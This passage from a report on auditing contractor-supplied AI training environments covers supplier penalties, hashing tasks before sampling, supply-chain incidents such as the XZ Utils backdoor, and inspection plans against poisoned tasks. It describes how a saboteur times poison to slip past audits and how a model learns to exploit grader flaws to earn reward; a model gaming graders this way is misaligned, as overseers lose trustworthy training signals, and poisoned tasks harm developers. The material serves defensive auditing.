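A firm that must pay for any sabotage it discovers may prefer not to look. Polinsky and Shavell cite research on companies that have this incentive when monitoring their employees could expose the company to liability. A contract could reduce the problem by treating suppliers more leniently if they report a poisoned task before the developer finds it. For instance, the developer could remove all tasks by the contractor who wrote it and pay for the rest of the delivery. The warning would also let the developer check that contractor's earlier work.

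### What penalties cost honest suppliers

Heavy penalties are expensive for honest suppliers if reviewers sometimes mistake accidental faults for sabotage. Suppose this happens to one honest delivery in ten, and the developer refuses to pay for that delivery. A supplier that needs an average of $1 million per delivery then has to charge 11% more. If it also loses a $500,000 deposit each time, it has to charge 17% more. Suppliers that cannot raise their prices may leave the market, and Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken penalties discourage people from taking part in an activity.

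The suppliers that stay may also become too cautious. When inspectors can misjudge how careful someone was, people often take more care than is worthwhile to reduce the risk of being wrongly found at fault. A task supplier might avoid complicated environments because reviewers are more likely to misread them, even though a model may learn the most from these tasks.

A developer can limit these costs by making the penalty depend on the seriousness of the fault and the strength of the evidence. Polinsky and Shavell similarly conclude that when one inspection can reveal several kinds of offence, such as a police patrol that may see both littering and speeding, penalties should rise with the harm and only the most harmful acts should carry the maximum. For an ordinary lenient grader, the supplier could repair the task or refund its price. The developer would need evidence of intent, such as a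 hidden trigger or a series of related faults by one author, to reject the whole delivery and keep the deposit.

The developer also has a financial interest in the verdict, since it saves $1 million by rejecting the delivery and gains another $500,000 if it keeps the deposit. Suppliers would have more reason to accept such terms if an independent reviewer decided disputes and forfeited deposits went to someone other than the developer.

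## What does a passed audit prove once an environment changes?

A passed audit is evidence about the files that reviewers read, as they were on the day of the audit. Training may start weeks later and last for months, and the audit cannot catch poison added during that time. A developer can greatly reduce this risk by recording the exact contents of every task before drawing the sample, then refusing to train on anything that differs from that record. Outside services, tasks added later, and flaws that only a better model will find need other precautions.

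### Clean when checked, poisoned when used

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone training a model on them has to download the images. Each address belongs to a domain, such as example.com, which anyone can buy if the owner stops paying for it. The person who compiled the list may therefore have seen a harmless picture where a later user downloads a poisoned one. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) called this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They showed that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two popular datasets, though they knew of no real attack of this kind.

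A training environment has more parts that can change.

| Part | How it can change after the audit | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's files | The supplier sends a correction or update | Treat the update as a new delivery |
| Container image | Someone moves its label to a different image | Request the image by its hash, not its label |
| Packages installed at start-up | The publisher, or someone who has broken in, releases a new version | Store copies of the packages |
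| Live website | Its owner edits it, or the domain changes hands | Use a saved copy |
| Grader model run by another company | The company replaces the model or its instructions | Run a fixed model in-house |
| Tasks generated during training | Each run creates tasks that nobody has seen | Save every task and sample from the log |

Such changes are common even without an attacker, as the repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 showed.

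Labels such as "version 2" are risky because they look permanent, but anyone with the right access can point them at different software. In March 2026, attackers did this to Trivy, a widely used tool that scans software for security flaws. They redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of one Trivy component to malicious code (Microsoft, 2026). Companies that requested a version they trusted then ran the attackers' code, and the scans still finished normally.

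The same campaign reached LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers wanted passwords and data, and there are no reports that they altered any training tasks. But someone who can break into a supplier this way might also be able to change its tasks.

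### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is free data-compression software that many Linux systems include. In March 2024 a programmer noticed that logins on his test system were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to a backdoor in the two latest releases of XZ Utils (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). Few Linux systems had adopted those releases yet, but anyone who had approved an earlier version and accepted updates automatically could have installed the backdoor.

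The backdoored releases of XZ Utils carried a genuine signature from Jia Tan, who helped run the project. Larhzu (2024), the project's other maintainer, says the code that triggered the backdoor was only in the packages users downloaded and never in the public repository, so someone reviewing the repository would not have seen it. A task auditor should therefore read the exact copy that the training software will load, not a version on the supplier's website.

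AI agents have a similar weakness. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a later update can make a harmless coding-agent plugin malicious.

### Recording the pool before drawing the sample

A file's cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, changes if anyone alters a single character of the file, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same one. A developer can use hashes to tie the audit to the training run:

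1. The supplier delivers everything the tasks need, including container images, packages and saved web pages.
2. The developer calculates a hash for every item and stores the list where neither the supplier nor the training team can alter it.
3. Only then does the developer draw the random sample.
4. Reviewers read the stored copies of the sampled items.
5. During training, the software recalculates the hash of each item it loads and refuses any item that doesn't match the list.

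The second step must come before the third. Otherwise, someone who saw the selection could poison the unselected tasks before they were hashed, and the hashes would record the poisoned versions.

Election officials follow the same order, fixing the records before drawing the sample. Under the 2020 version of the Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 434-261-116*, counties that audited ballots this way had to submit a hashed list of their ballots by the sixth day after the election. The state chose the starting number for its random draw at a public meeting on the seventh day. *MERGE* (2024), a paper on verifiable voting, similarly says that an audit of electronic vote records must work however an adversary falsifies them, provided the adversary commits to the records before the draw.

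*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends hashes for AI training data too. It advises users to discard any download that fails its hash check. If the database that holds the training data fails its own security check, it advises them to abort the training run and look for changes.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an image that a website has resized. For training tasks, the main problem is repairs, because each of the hundreds of fixes the Avalon-M1 team made would have changed a hash. A developer can treat a repaired task as a new item, give it a new hash, record who changed it and make it eligible for the next random draw.

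Reviewers who read only the lines that changed save a lot of time, but they can miss an attack split between files, as the XZ Utils backdoor was. Most of that backdoor was hidden in what looked like test files, which were harmless without a small piece of code elsewhere. A reviewer who saw only that small piece might not have understood what it did.

If a cloud company runs the training, the developer also needs evidence that the company used the recorded items. AFTune's checks are meant to provide that evidence.

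### What hashes cannot fix

A matching hash shows only that an item hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance from New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) and its partners, points out that it doesn't reveal changes made before publication. The developer still depends on its reviewers to catch tasks that were poisoned before delivery.

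Rebuilding software from its source has the same limit. Some projects let outsiders repeat the build and check that they get an identical program. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), a study of the XZ case, notes that this doesn't help if everyone starts from a compromised source package.

Outside services are the hardest problem, because the developer has no file to hash. It can record a website's address or a grader model's name, but both can stay the same while the responses change.

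For a website, the developer can save a copy and train on that, but the timing of the copy matters. Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia's official snapshots were made by copying articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page just before it was copied. Other users usually remove vandalism within minutes, but the edit would stay in the snapshot. A developer should therefore copy websites at unpredictable times and draw the audit sample from the saved copy.

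A developer will find it harder to copy a grader model that another company runs. It could instead use a model with downloadable weights, whose files it can hash. If it must use the outside service, it could submit the same 100 old rollouts every day and check whether their scores change. This would reveal a general change in the grading, but not one that affects only answers containing an attacker's trigger. Saving each grade with its rollout would at least let auditors check a random sample later.

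Some environments generate new tasks during training. Hashing the generator's code shows that the code is unchanged, but the generator may still produce tasks that no reviewer has seen. If the generator uses random numbers, the developer can record the random seed and recreate every task later. If it uses an outside language model, the model may give different results the second time, so the developer has to save each task.

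### How an old audit loses its value

The earlier audit of 297 out of 10,000 tasks has a 95% chance of catching an attack that uses 200 tasks when s = 0.5. Suppose the developer then replaces a random 10% of the pool each month and audits none of the replacements.

Let c be the share replaced each month. After t months, a share (1 − c)^t of the pool is still original. If the pool now contains D poisoned tasks, spread evenly over old and new, the chance that the audit caught at least one of them is

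P ≈ 1 − (1 − s × (n/N) × (1 − c)^t)^D

| Months since the audit | Share of the pool that is original | P, poison spread evenly | P, poison only in new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | – |
| 1 | 90% | 93% | 0% |
| 3 | 73% | 89% | 0% |
| 6 | 53% | 79% | 0% |
| 12 | 28% | 57% | 0% |

An attacker who knows that the developer audits only once will wait until after the audit to add poisoned tasks, so a passed audit is less durable than the third column suggests. The 1,000 new tasks added in the first month could easily include 200 poisoned ones.

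Reviewing about 3% of each month's new tasks, or 30 tasks a month, is better than repeating the whole audit every six months. A six-month schedule would still leave new tasks unchecked between audits. The monthly reviews cover the same share of tasks as the first audit did, and ten months of them takes about as many reviews.

This works whether the poisoned tasks arrive all at once or gradually. If all 200 arrive in one month, the audit has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 20 arrive each month, each monthly audit has a 26% chance, and the combined chance after ten months is again about 95%. A slow attack can take longer to detect, though. After five months, the attacker has delivered 100 poisoned tasks, and there is still a 22% chance that reviewers have caught none of them.

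Reviewers don't need to reread tasks whose hashes haven't changed unless they have since learned about a kind of poison they would have missed before.

### Inspecting a continuous stream

Some developers add tasks every day instead of receiving monthly deliveries. Factories with conveyor belts also have to inspect a continuous flow of items. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes a solution that Harold Dodge proposed in 1943. The inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction *f*. As soon as one of those is bad, the inspector goes back to checking every item until another *i* in a row are good.

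Suppose i = 100 and f = 5%, and reviewers recognise every bad task they read. If a steady share p of tasks is bad, the share that reviewers read in the long run is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

| Bad tasks arriving (p) | Share of tasks read (F) | Bad tasks left if reviewers replace those they find |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 28% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% |

The plan requires little reading when the tasks are good and a lot when they are bad. As long as p stays constant, the share of bad tasks left in the pool averages at most about 1.5%, whatever p is.

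A saboteur has no reason to keep quality constant. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a limit when quality varies, but a higher one. Hryniewicz gives this limit as (1 − f)/(1 + if), which is 15.8% in this example, about ten times the limit for constant quality.

The worst case is an attacker who knows which stage the inspection is in. He delivers 100 clean tasks while reviewers read everything, then only poisoned ones once they switch to spot-checking 5% of tasks. On average, reviewers catch the twentieth poisoned task, so 19 of every 120 tasks are poisoned and get through. Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this "evil demon" unrealistic in a factory, but it fairly describes a saboteur who can see the audits. The developer should therefore keep the current stage secret and select each task with an independent 5% chance.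 The plan also allows checking every twentieth task, but an attacker could then predict which tasks will be checked.

Under Dodge's plan, reviewers who find a bad item check the items that follow. After sabotage, the developer also has to check the same author's earlier work for poisoned tasks that got through. If s = 0.5, each poisoned task has only a 2.5% chance of being both read and recognised during the sampling stage, so on average about 39 will get through before reviewers catch the first.

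A clean run of 100 tasks is also too short to show that the attack has ended. If 2% of tasks are still poisoned and s = 0.5, reviewers have a 37% chance of finding nothing in 100 tasks and a 5% chance in 300, as the rule of three predicts. The plan should count only faults that look deliberate. If it also counted ordinary faults, and 5% of tasks had them, reviewers would read 90% of all tasks.

### The same environment with a better model

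An environment can become dangerous even if nobody changes it. A grader may have a flaw that the model can't yet exploit, so no rollout shows it. As the model improves, it may find the flaw, earn reward for exploiting it and learn to do so more often. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model might cheat at a bug-fixing task by looking up later versions of the project, which contain the fix. Rollouts from a model that can't yet use version-control software wouldn't show this flaw.

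A saboteur could leave such a gap on purpose, choosing one too difficult for current models to exploit so that trial attempts before training look normal. Developers may also reuse a task in several training runs, and the model in the last run may be far more capable than the one whose rollouts the auditors read.

Reviewers therefore have to sample rollouts throughout a run. Suppose 200 of 10,000 tasks have the same hidden gap, and the model exploits it in 0.1% of their rollouts in the first quarter of training, 1% in the second, 5% in the third and 25% in the last. The team can read 600 rollouts, each from a different task. With the earlier formula for rollouts, and reviewers who always recognise the cheating, the results are:

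| When the team reads the 600 rollouts | P |
|---|---|
| All in the first quarter | 1% |
| 150 in each quarter | 61% |
| All in the last quarter | 95% |

Waiting until the last quarter to read rollouts gives the best chance of detection, but by then the model has already learned to cheat. Spreading the reading evenly is safer, but it has only a 17% chance of finding the problem before the last quarter. A team could do better by reading extra rollouts whenever an environment's scores rise suddenly, while still reading a random sample to catch attacks that don't affect the scores.

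Before reusing old tasks, the developer can also have its newest model try to cheat on them. Barber and Denain heard that making a grader robust takes many rounds of such testing. The developer should record which model it used in each round, because the hashes will still match even after a newer model makes those tests out of date.
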